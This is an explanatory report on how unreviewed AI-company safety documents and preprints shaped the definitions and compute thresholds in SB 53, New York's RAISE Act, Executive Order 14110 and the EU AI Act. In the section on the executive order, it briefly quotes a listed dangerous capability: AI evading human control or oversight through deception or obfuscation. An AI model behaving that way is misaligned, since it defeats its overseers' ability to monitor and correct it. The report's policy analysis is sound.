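# How Unreviewed Industry Safety Reports Shape AI Laws and Thresholds

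## Company safety documents and the rules they feed

AI companies are the main source of public information about the dangers of their own models. They publish how they trained a model, which hazardous tasks it can help with, how they tested it and at what point they would withhold it from release. They publish most of these documents without peer review, in which a journal or conference asks independent specialists to assess a paper before publication. Instead, they post them on their own websites or on preprint servers, which are public archives for research papers.

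Since 2023, governments in Europe and the United States have written rules for the AI models that company safety documents cover. Some of the definitions, danger thresholds and test methods in those rules also appear in the company documents. In some cases officials took them from the company documents, and in others both sides used an older source. In still other cases, a statute requires the company to supply the content itself.

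### The documents

In a technical report, a company's own researchers describe a model or a study. The company publishes the report itself or posts it as a preprint. Colleagues may comment on drafts, but no outside editor can request another experiment or reject the paper. The company can revise the report at any time, and earlier versions may become unavailable unless they were posted on a preprint server.

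A system card is a document that a developer's staff write and publish with a model to report its safety tests and their results. Outside evaluators sometimes run part of the testing, but the company generally chooses whom to invite and decides what goes into the card. Gluck explains in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that California requires developers of the largest models to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators, and lets them do so in a system card. Companies began writing system cards voluntarily, and the cards they write can now meet a legal requirement.

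A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. Management adopts the framework and can change it. California does not require an official to approve the framework or any change to it, but a large developer must review its framework every year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new text and its reasons for the change. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that bears on cybersecurity or national security if it keeps the full text for five years.

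Policy preprints differ from all of these because they are about the rules themselves. University researchers, non-profit staff and company employees often write them together, and the co-authors jointly control later versions. Some eventually pass peer review, perhaps long after legislators have read them. The company's involvement is easy to miss because a government paper that cites such a preprint will usually give surnames and a year but not employers.

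### The rules

The rules differ in legal force but have a common core. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine texts: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a set of international commitments and a proposal by the AI company Anthropic. All nine call for developers to adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them.

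The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model and heavier ones on providers whose models pose "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm. The AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, began enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*,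 2026). Amendments in 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but did not delay the duties for general-purpose models.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives those companies a way to show they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

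US President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told developers to report to the government on models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but according to CSIS, it inspired the compute thresholds in later state bills.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from the Seoul summit of May 2024. The companies that signed, 20 by CSIS's count, promised to publish safety frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable. The commitments are voluntary, and no regulator enforces them.

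Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, after heavy opposition from industry, and commissioned an expert report on what the state should do instead. The bill would have put duties on developers, the suppliers of their computing power, and auditors. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, then wrote the much lighter SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", which the statute defines by training compute, and places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework.

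New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the legislature in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened registration in November 2026, and the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Comparisons from 2025 often describe the text passed that June, which differs in several places from the one that now takes effect.

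Illinois has since enacted a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. Congress could still override all three states' laws. In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, so the state laws' vocabulary might remain in use even if Congress overrode the laws themselves.

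### How a document reaches a rule

Company safety documents influence rules most visibly through citation. Impact assessments, expert reports and explanatory notes precede a rule and cite sources. Newsom's expert report, for example, came out in June 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature. If such a paper relies on a system card for a claim about what models can do, the footnote shows it.

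Company employees also take part directly in rulemaking by co-writing policy preprints, sitting on advisory groups and negotiating over drafts. CSIS judges that the Seoul commitments probably grew out of repeated negotiations with AI firms in the weeks before the summit. If so, the signatories helped write the text they signed. This kind of influence is harder to trace, because a list of advisers shows who took part but seldom who contributed which sentence. Companies can also stay involved after a text is final. Signatories of the EU code, for example, have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to make sure that everyone applies the code consistently.

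Consultations leave a much fuller record. US federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before deciding, and anyone can attach evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments from 40 federal consultations that touched on AI. Commenters of every kind cited preprints, and they commonly cited their own work, so a company can put its own unreviewed report in front of an agency this way. Many of the consultations have not yet led to any regulation, so the researchers had no outcome against which to test the comments' influence. After adjusting for length, they found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, and they saw little sign that comments alone let industry overwhelm regulators with technical material.

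Companies also write documents specifically for lawmakers. Anthropic published its Frontier Model Transparency Framework while the main state bills were under discussion and recommended it for use at federal, state or international level. The laws that followed resemble it closely, though not completely. CSIS notes with some surprise that the proposal doesn't cover protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would want to copy. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure their weights, so that duty came from a source other than Anthropic's proposal.

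A statute can also let companies write part of the rule themselves. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk but lets each large developer define the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose one. The developer must explain how it defines and assesses those thresholds, in a document that it can later revise. The EU's AI Act has drawn similar criticism. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

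Industry can also influence AI laws without any safety document, and a search for citations and borrowed phrases would miss that influence. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 grew weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. The history of one clause fits that account. In July 2025 legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator, but the final text only requires developers to disclose whether they used one. New York dropped a similar duty after fierce opposition, while Illinois kept it.

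### Four grades of evidence

Since the routes leave different traces, it helps to grade the evidence for each supposed borrowing. Each grade below applies to one concept in a rule, so a law can receive several. The examples, including the AI company Halden, are invented.

| Grade | Evidence needed | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | The official text, or a preparatory paper for it, cites the company document. | A ministry's impact assessment for a bill on model testing has a footnote to Halden's latest system card. |
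| Shared wording | Distinctive language appears in the company document first and in the rule later. | In March Halden's safety framework warns of models that "carry a beginner past the last hard step". A bill introduced in November contains the same phrase. |
| Delegated | The law leaves the content to the company. | A statute orders every developer to decide how many failed safety tests will stop a release. Halden settles on three. |
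| Similar only | The ideas match, and no documentary link is known. | Halden retests its models every six months. A new law requires the same interval, and nothing in its preparatory papers mentions Halden. |

A citation is good evidence that officials knew of a document but weaker evidence that it changed anything. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 US federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, and Love thinks they did so because a record of having considered the comments helps in court. A footnote citing a system card may serve the same purpose, so it has to be read in context to see whether officials relied on the card or only acknowledged it.

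Shared wording can also mislead because two texts may draw on the same earlier one. New York's bill of June 2025 set its threshold for critical harm at 100 people dead or seriously injured and identified large developers by their spending on computing power. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the version that takes effect in 2027, which has a threshold of more than 50 people and a revenue test of $500 million. Both match SB 53, which California enacted between the two versions. Someone who found the same figures in a company's framework and compared it only with the New York act would conclude that the state had borrowed from industry, when California's law is the more likely source. The dates therefore have to be checked against every earlier text with the same wording, including other laws.

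"Delegated" is the easiest grade to establish because the evidence is in the statute. It shows who controls the content of a rule from now on, but not that the company asked for that control. Legislators may have their own reasons for granting it. For example, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency on the ground that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

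"Similar only" means it is not known whether a company influenced the concept. Private meetings leave few written records, so companies probably did influence some of the concepts in this grade. Other similarities will be coincidence, or two groups of specialists reaching the same obvious answer.

### Influence is not yet capture

Proof that a rule borrowed from a company's document does not show that the borrowing harmed the public. Political scientists call the harmful case regulatory capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines it as an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges capture therefore needs to give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could disprove, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's,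 and show that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

Most accusations of capture stop well short of this. Scholars have compared regulatory decisions with the regulated industry's wishes for decades, but Carpenter (2013) argues in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that few of these studies could rule out other explanations. An agency may be representing firms legitimately, or the industry and the public may want the same thing. Any rule leaves some firms better off than others, so a search for winners nearly always finds some. Tran and colleagues apply Carpenter's caution to AI, arguing that agreement between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture.

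Industry approval of the RAISE Act does not show whether the act is weak. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, praised Hochul for aligning it largely with California's law, because that gave companies clearer expectations across state lines. A rule that industry likes might be weak, or it might equally be a sensible one that spares firms from following two sets of definitions. CSIS's finding that the state bills which became law were the modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" is also consistent with either possibility.

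A company's openly stated wish to influence the law also doesn't prove that it succeeded. Carpenter and Moss give the example of Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who in 1892 advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would come to share the railroads' view in time. Generations of writers quoted Olney's letter as proof that the railroads had captured the commission, but it records only a prediction by one man with a stake in the outcome. Anthropic's proposal to legislators likewise shows what the company wanted, and evidence of whether it got it has to come from the bills.

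The lobbying over SB 53 comes closer to meeting the standard, because the industry acted and the bill's text changed. The case for capture still lacks an argument that the lost provisions would have served the public better than the law California has. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, from weak capture, where industry pressure has made the rule less beneficial to the public but the rule is still better than none. If SB 53 is captured at all, weak capture seems more plausible, because the law requires disclosures that companies could previously skip.

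## What counts as unreviewed, and how much of it reaches policymakers

A document is unreviewed if no journal or conference had accepted it after peer review by the time officials relied on it. The definition specifies a time because a document's status can change. Calling a document unreviewed doesn't imply that it is poor or that review would have improved it.

People outside a company often see its documents before publication without reviewing them in this sense.

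| Outside scrutiny | Who picks the outsiders | What the outsiders can do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | Nothing | Unreviewed |
| Informal comment | The authors | Suggest changes, which the authors may ignore | Unreviewed |
| Company-chosen evaluator | The company | Test the model or check the company's tests | Unreviewed |
| Journal or conference review | An editor or programme committee | Ask for changes or recommend rejection | Reviewed, once accepted |

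Posting a paper on a preprint server does not count as peer review. *Everyone Else Does It*, an interview study of computing researchers by Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes the servers' checks as basic screening for problems such as plagiarism or offensive content. Most papers appear within a few days.

A paper on such a server may still have passed review, because some researchers post their work only after a conference accepts it. arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, now requires this for review articles and position papers in that field, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. The rule could affect safety research more than most topics. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) used a classifier to estimate the share of review papers in each computer science topic, and safety research had the highest, at 59.7 percent. A company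 can still publish an unreviewed position paper on its own website.

### Three test cases

A system card is unreviewed even if it includes an outside evaluator's test results, because nobody outside the company could reject the card. If the evaluator publishes its own report, that report is classified separately. Using a peer-reviewed benchmark (a standard set of test questions) doesn't make a card reviewed either, because the reviewers assessed the benchmark but not the company's use of it on a new model.

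A company preprint becomes a reviewed paper when a conference accepts it. Suppose Halden, the invented company, posts a preprint in March, a legislative committee cites it in June and a conference accepts it in September. The committee relied on an unreviewed paper, even though the paper was later accepted. An agency that cites the accepted version in October relies on a reviewed one. If Halden adds an experiment in November, that experiment is unreviewed even though the paper still carries the conference's name.

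Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 77 percent of computer science preprints on arXiv eventually appeared in peer-reviewed venues. In one case from outside the AI companies, Strauss, Moure and colleagues posted *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* as a preprint in 2025, and the journal IEEE Access published a peer-reviewed version in 2026.

A preprint by company and university authors together is also unreviewed until a journal or conference accepts it. The university authors may be independent of the company, but they can't independently review their own paper. To trace influence, it makes sense to record a link to the company if even one author worked there. Tran and colleagues use the same rule to decide when a commenter is citing its own research. The rule includes papers with one company employee among thirty academics, so a link doesn't show who controlled the content.

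### What commenters send to US agencies

The best available count of preprints reaching policymakers comes from Tran and colleagues' study of federal consultations. They searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for AI terms and got 208 results. From these they kept 10 agencies' 40 dockets, the public files of individual consultations. Each docket had to be strongly related to AI and to have led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

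The dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They then removed files with little readable text and duplicates from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments.

To extract the citations, the researchers marked up about a hundred comments by hand, then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, worked examples and separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. Compared with the hand-marked comments, roughly 80 percent of the citations the model extracted were correct, and it found between 81 and 90 percent of those it should have found. The researchers sorted the resulting 26,540 citations into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites. They then looked up whether each research article had passed peer review by the date of the comment. When they checked 180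 of these results by hand, 94 percent were right.

Preprints made up 41.9 percent of citations to research (1,867 of 4,451). The raw share ranged from 26.4 percent for trade associations to 51 percent for civil society groups, but no difference between types of commenter remained significant after the researchers adjusted for comment length and variation among organisations.

The commenters cited 921 distinct preprints, and 401 of them (43.5 percent) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Tran and colleagues compare this with an estimate of up to 66 percent for computer science preprints and suggest that many of the recent preprints cited haven't had time to get through review. Commenters may also often cite reports whose authors never meant to submit them for peer review.

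The 41.9 percent leaves out most of what companies publish about their own models' safety. A system card or safety framework on a company's site would normally count as a website, and websites received 14,403 citations, 54 percent of the total. Tran and colleagues separated out news, educational and social media sites but did not classify the content of the rest, which they say could include technical reports and company blog posts. So unreviewed material must make up far more than 41.9 percent of everything the commenters cited, but the study can't show how much of it is company safety evidence.

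For comments of equal length, universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and civil society groups more than three times as often. When businesses cited research by their own staff, 64.1 percent of those citations were to preprints, compared with 48.6 percent for civil society groups and 38.5 percent for universities.

The business figure rests on only 117 citations, 75 of them to preprints. A simple calculation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 55 to 72 percent, but it assumes that the citations are independent. They probably aren't, because a company that cites one of its own preprints may well cite several. Tran and colleagues present the pattern only as a direction for further study.

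Just 38 commenting organisations produced 55 percent of all self-citations, including links to their own websites, and only 10 of the 38 were businesses.

### Why the comments give little support for capture

Tran and colleagues tested for "information capture", the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's term for the advantage well-resourced participants gain in rulemaking through the sheer volume of technical information they submit. If AI companies were doing this through public comments, businesses should have supplied more technical evidence than other commenters. Businesses supplied less, and they did not stand out in how often they cited themselves.

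The argument seems right, but a count of citations is a rough measure of technical material. A company can describe its internal tests for ten pages without citing anything. The researchers also excluded every attachment after the first, because they wanted the evidence that commenters cite directly. Only 165 submissions had more than one attachment, and most of the extra files were duplicates or supplementary material. But if a company attached its own technical report as a later file, the researchers would have left it out.

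Industry also submits comments through trade associations, which often represent the same companies that comment individually. The associations cited government and legal sources at two to three times the rate that businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations may divide the work, with companies relying on informal sources and associations arguing in the terms that agencies use.

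Comments can't show what happens in private meetings, or who proposed a particular sentence in a bill. Tran and colleagues point out that industry has an enormous advantage over other groups in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. Federal dockets also don't cover California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the EU AI Act, which came from other legislatures.

Some of the lobbying on state bills is public. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025), a campaign group's record of company positions, lists Google DeepMind as an opponent of California's SB 1047 in 2024. Tech:NYC opposed the RAISE Act in 2025 but later praised the final version. According to the institute, Tech:NYC argued that the bill was too broad and could conflict with federal policy, which it could argue without a technical report. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps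 how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes research that found that one of the most common ways industry exerts influence is by promoting narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation".

### A rise in preprint citation, but among scholars

A 2025 study by Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne found that preprint citation in scholarly articles about AI policy rose from about 5 percent in 2015 to 40 percent in 2024. Tran and colleagues write that their 41.9 percent closely matches this result, but they wrongly describe the study as covering AI policy documents. Suh and Byrne did not count government documents, so their result does not show what officials cite.

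Suh, Bang and Han (2025) explain the method in a closely related paper, *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*. They searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for papers with the keywords "AI" and "policy" and counted those that cited at least one arXiv preprint. They state that they did not study official policy documents.

| Region | 2015 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
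| United States | 2.8% | 50.4% | 37.8% |
| Europe | 4.8% | 40.9% | 38.4% |
| South Korea | 0% | 44.9% | 42.2% |

These are shares of papers, whereas Tran and colleagues calculated a share of citations. A paper with one preprint among its hundred references counts in full in Suh and colleagues' measure, but in Tran and colleagues' measure it adds only one preprint citation out of a hundred. The two studies therefore both found about 40 percent by coincidence.

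The keyword search may also have inflated the rise. In machine learning, a "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its actions, so the search could have picked up technical papers unrelated to government. Such papers tend to cite arXiv heavily.

Suh and colleagues suggest that the COVID-19 pandemic and the release of ChatGPT sped up the change, but they ran no statistical tests. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (Miura and Sakata, 2026) offers stronger evidence on preprints in general. It compares citations in long-established journals with the rate expected if authors had no preference between preprints and journal articles. A growing share of the citations went to preprints with no journal version, and the growing supply of preprints did not explain the shift. Preprint citation grew more slowly during the pandemic, contrary to Suh and colleagues' suggestion.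 Citing unreviewed work is thus a practice that extends well beyond AI policy.

### What governments cite

*Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development* (Cabral and Salles-Filho, 2024) found that the research cited in AI policy documents came predominantly from high-impact journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Officials may well be more selective than commenters about what they cite, but the finding also depends on which references the researchers could see.

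Their data came from Overton, a searchable index of policy documents from governments, think tanks and international bodies. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* that Overton identifies a scholarly reference by its DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers register for academic work. A system card on a company's website normally has no DOI, so it would not be counted however often officials cited it in impact assessments. Even ordinary research is rarely cited in the index. Murat and colleagues found a scholarly reference in only 7.7 percent of its 17.5 million documents.

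Research can also reach a government indirectly. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, traced more than 1.6 million links between research articles and nearly 10,000 AI policy documents, and found that intergovernmental organisations often pass research on to other policymakers. A company's report could take the same route, in which case a ministry would cite the international body and the company's name would appear only in that body's references. The International AI Safety Report marks its industry sources, which makes this easier to trace.

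An older study, *MAIR* (2021), came closer to answering the question. It matched 196 AI policy documents against papers on arXiv and found that 37 of the documents cited 146 papers between them. It did not report how many of those papers came from companies. It also noted that policy documents often cite companies' ethics guidelines, but it left those guidelines out of its collection. Its researchers last downloaded policy documents in March 2021, before any of the AI laws discussed here were enacted.

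Companies produce much of the research that officials might consult. In their 2025 preprint, Strauss and colleagues reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the leading US universities they compared. But those citations measure the companies' standing among researchers, and officials may rely on different work.

None of these studies counts how often company reports appear in the preparatory papers for AI laws, and a limited search found no other study that does. There are individual examples, including a California committee analysis that cites system cards, but without a count it's hard to say whether they are typical. To get a count, researchers would have to go through the footnotes of the preparatory papers, including references without a DOI, and record who published each source and whether it had passed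 peer review when it was cited.

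## "Frontier model" and the training-compute threshold

Training compute is a good concept to trace to its source first because it determines which developers most of the other duties cover. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Neither law includes a reason for its threshold.

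### Counting operations

A language model contains a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The text itself comes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Researchers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To predict a token, the model performs about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works out how to adjust every parameter to reduce the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 more operations per parameter.

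Suppose Halden, the invented company, trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (5×10^11) × (3.3×10^13), or about 9.9×10^25 operations, just short of the 10^26 threshold. Training on another trillion tokens would raise the total to 1.02×10^26 and make it a frontier model under California law, although its users would probably notice no difference.

For recent models with a "mixture of experts" design, N in the formula should include only the parameters used for each token, because each token passes through only part of the network. The formula also covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as coding problems and the training program reinforces the successful attempts. This also takes compute, and developers rarely disclose how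 much.

### Why compute stands in for capability

The idea that compute predicts what a model can do comes mostly from two company papers, although researchers at Baidu had reported similar patterns in 2017. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how a model's loss, or average error in predicting text, depends on the model's size, data and training compute. Loss fell smoothly as each of the three grew, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Ten times as much compute, used as efficiently as possible, lowered the loss by about 11 percent.

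In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised earlier guidance on how to divide compute between model size and training data. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that companies had been building models too large for the amount of text they used, and that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher at about the same compute because it trained on more than four times as many tokens.

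Neither paper tested whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. A legislator who bases a legal threshold on falling loss has to assume that lower loss brings broader ability and that broader ability brings danger. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Rules that rely on a proxy for another proxy are especially likely to drift from their original purpose.

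### The error in the DeepMind paper

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance of parameters and tokens in three ways. For one of them they fitted a formula for the loss, L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other two terms shrink as N and D grow. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered the data from a chart in DeepMind's paper and refitted the formula. The published values matched the data poorly and disagreed with DeepMind's other two methods. The confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow, because DeepMind would have needed more than 600,000 training runs to justify them and had probably done fewer than 500. One of DeepMind's researchers later explained that the fitting program had stopped too early because the team had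 averaged the errors instead of summing them.

Peer review had not caught the mistake. The NeurIPS conference accepted the paper in 2022 and gave it an award.

The mistake hardly matters for a compute threshold. Under the published values, the best use of 10^26 operations is to train a model with about 330 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, while the corrected values give about 1 trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens. Both models take 10^26 operations to train, so the law would treat them alike. According to the corrected formula, a developer who followed the published values would get a loss only about 0.3 percent higher than one who followed the corrected values.

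The mistake could greatly affect an outsider's estimate of whether a model exceeds the threshold. Suppose someone learns that a model has 500 billion parameters and assumes that its developer chose the best number of training tokens for that size. The published values then imply about 2.5×10^26 operations, which is above California's threshold, while the corrected values imply about 2.5×10^25, which is below it.

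### Where 10^26 came from

The earliest known proposal of 10^26 as a regulatory threshold is in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a policy preprint that first appeared in July 2023. The paper defines frontier AI models as highly capable, broadly trained models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Eight of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab. The others came mainly from universities and think tanks. The paper includes a note that its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

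The authors thought their own definition too imprecise for a law, so they added an appendix on how a regulator might write a better one. They made no "definite recommendation" but listed several options. One was to treat any broadly trained model above some amount of compute as potentially dangerous, and they gave 10^26 operations as an example. They also suggested exempting models below that figure, so that small and academic developers could be sure the rules did not apply to them.

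They gave good reasons for using compute. It correlates with the breadth and depth of a model's abilities, and a developer can calculate it before training starts. It is also expensive, so a company that can afford enough to reach the threshold can probably afford to comply. They gave very little justification for the number itself. A footnote puts the cost of 10^26 operations at nearly $100 million or more. They also believed that no broadly capable model had yet shown sufficiently dangerous capabilities, which would be a reason to set the threshold above every existing model, but they did not make that argument.

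Anderljung and colleagues also foresaw the main weakness of a compute threshold. As algorithms improve, the same number of operations will produce a more capable model each year, so models below the threshold become more likely to be dangerous. They suggested lowering the threshold by formula as new models do better on standard tests. They also warned that someone might take an openly released model from just below the threshold and train it past that point.

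President Biden's Executive Order 14110 followed on 30 October 2023. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" in general terms and set a reporting threshold for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Commerce Department was to replace this threshold with its own technical conditions. The order cites no source for either number.

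The general definition does resemble the preprint. Among its examples of dangerous ability, the order lists "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The preprint has "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". Both texts also mention non-experts designing biological or chemical weapons, and powerful cyberattacks. Two groups of writers are unlikely to have arrived at the phrase about deception independently, so the list gets the grade "shared wording". That grade holds only if the archived first version of the preprint, from July, has the same wording, because the current text dates from 7 November, eight days after the order.

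The 10^26 threshold is weaker evidence of borrowing than the phrase "frontier model". Officials who borrowed the phrase may well have taken the number from the same pages, but it is a round number, and anyone who wanted a threshold a little above the training compute of the largest 2023 models might have picked it. On its own, the number rates "similar only".

After the order, governments copied from one another. Senator Wiener's SB 1047 and SB 53 both use the order's phrase, "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". California may therefore have adopted an example from a company-linked appendix without anyone in Sacramento having read it.

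SB 1047 also shows that legislators knew a fixed compute threshold would become outdated. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that the version the state senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the Assembly replaced this clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million. The bill then no longer covered efficient models that used little compute, and it exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train, even if they used a great deal of compute. The $100 million figure matches the preprint's footnote, but anyone who estimated the cost of 10^26 operations at the time would have reached a similar figure.

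SB 53 dropped the cost test and kept the compute threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments removed models below the threshold from the bill, along with the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers it covers. A state department now reviews the definitions yearly, but only the legislature can change them.

The term "frontier model" came from AI companies. In May 2023 a DeepMind-led preprint, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, used "frontier" for models that were close to or beyond the most capable existing models and differed from them in scale, design or abilities. That July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The executive order did not use the term, and SB 1047 used it in its title but "covered model" in its definitions. SB 53 made "frontier model" the legal term and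 defined it by training compute alone, whereas companies had used it to refer to ability or danger.

### Where 10^25 came from

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act's threshold in December 2023. In a Q&A page published that month, the European Commission said that 10^25 covered the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. Officials therefore seem to have chosen the threshold to cover existing models rather than deriving it from a level of danger.

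To do so they needed a figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI had not published. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, data and training compute, citing competition and safety. In July 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published what it said were the model's details, including about 280 billion parameters in use per token and 13 trillion training tokens. Applying the formula to these numbers gives about 2.2×10^25 operations, and Epoch AI's estimate is 2.1×10^25. All the public figures were outside estimates, but the Commission has not said what it relied on, and OpenAI may have given officials a figure privately.

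If the Commission did use such an estimate, it had little room for error. An estimate of 2.1×10^25 is only about twice the threshold, so if the true figure were less than half the estimate, GPT-4 would fall outside the rule that officials said captured it.

The EU left itself more ways to correct a mistake than California, where compute is the only test. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the provider can try to rebut that presumption. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute because of its capabilities or reach, and it can amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

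| Concept in a rule | Closest source with company links | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The term "frontier model" (SB 53) | DeepMind-led preprint of May 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, the Frontier Model Forum | Shared wording, though the term was common by 2025 |
| Examples of dangerous ability (Executive Order 14110) | *Frontier AI Regulation* | Shared wording, if the July 2023 version had the phrase |
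| 10^26 operations (Executive Order 14110, then SB 1047 and SB 53) | *Frontier AI Regulation*, as an example | Similar only |
| $100 million training cost (SB 1047) | A footnote in *Frontier AI Regulation* | Similar only |
| 10^25 operations (EU AI Act) | None known; OpenAI withheld GPT-4's compute | No grade |

### The threshold in 2026

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed how its models compare with California's threshold of 10^26 operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less compute than that to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 scaling-law paper. McCandlish, another author of that paper and also an Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the figure includes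 training after pretraining, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

SB 53 adds the compute from the original training run to that from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. Anthropic appears to count compute in roughly the same way, so most of its 2026 models probably aren't frontier models under California law. This is less certain for models that update an earlier one, because the statute would include the earlier model's compute and it isn't clear whether Anthropic's totals include it.

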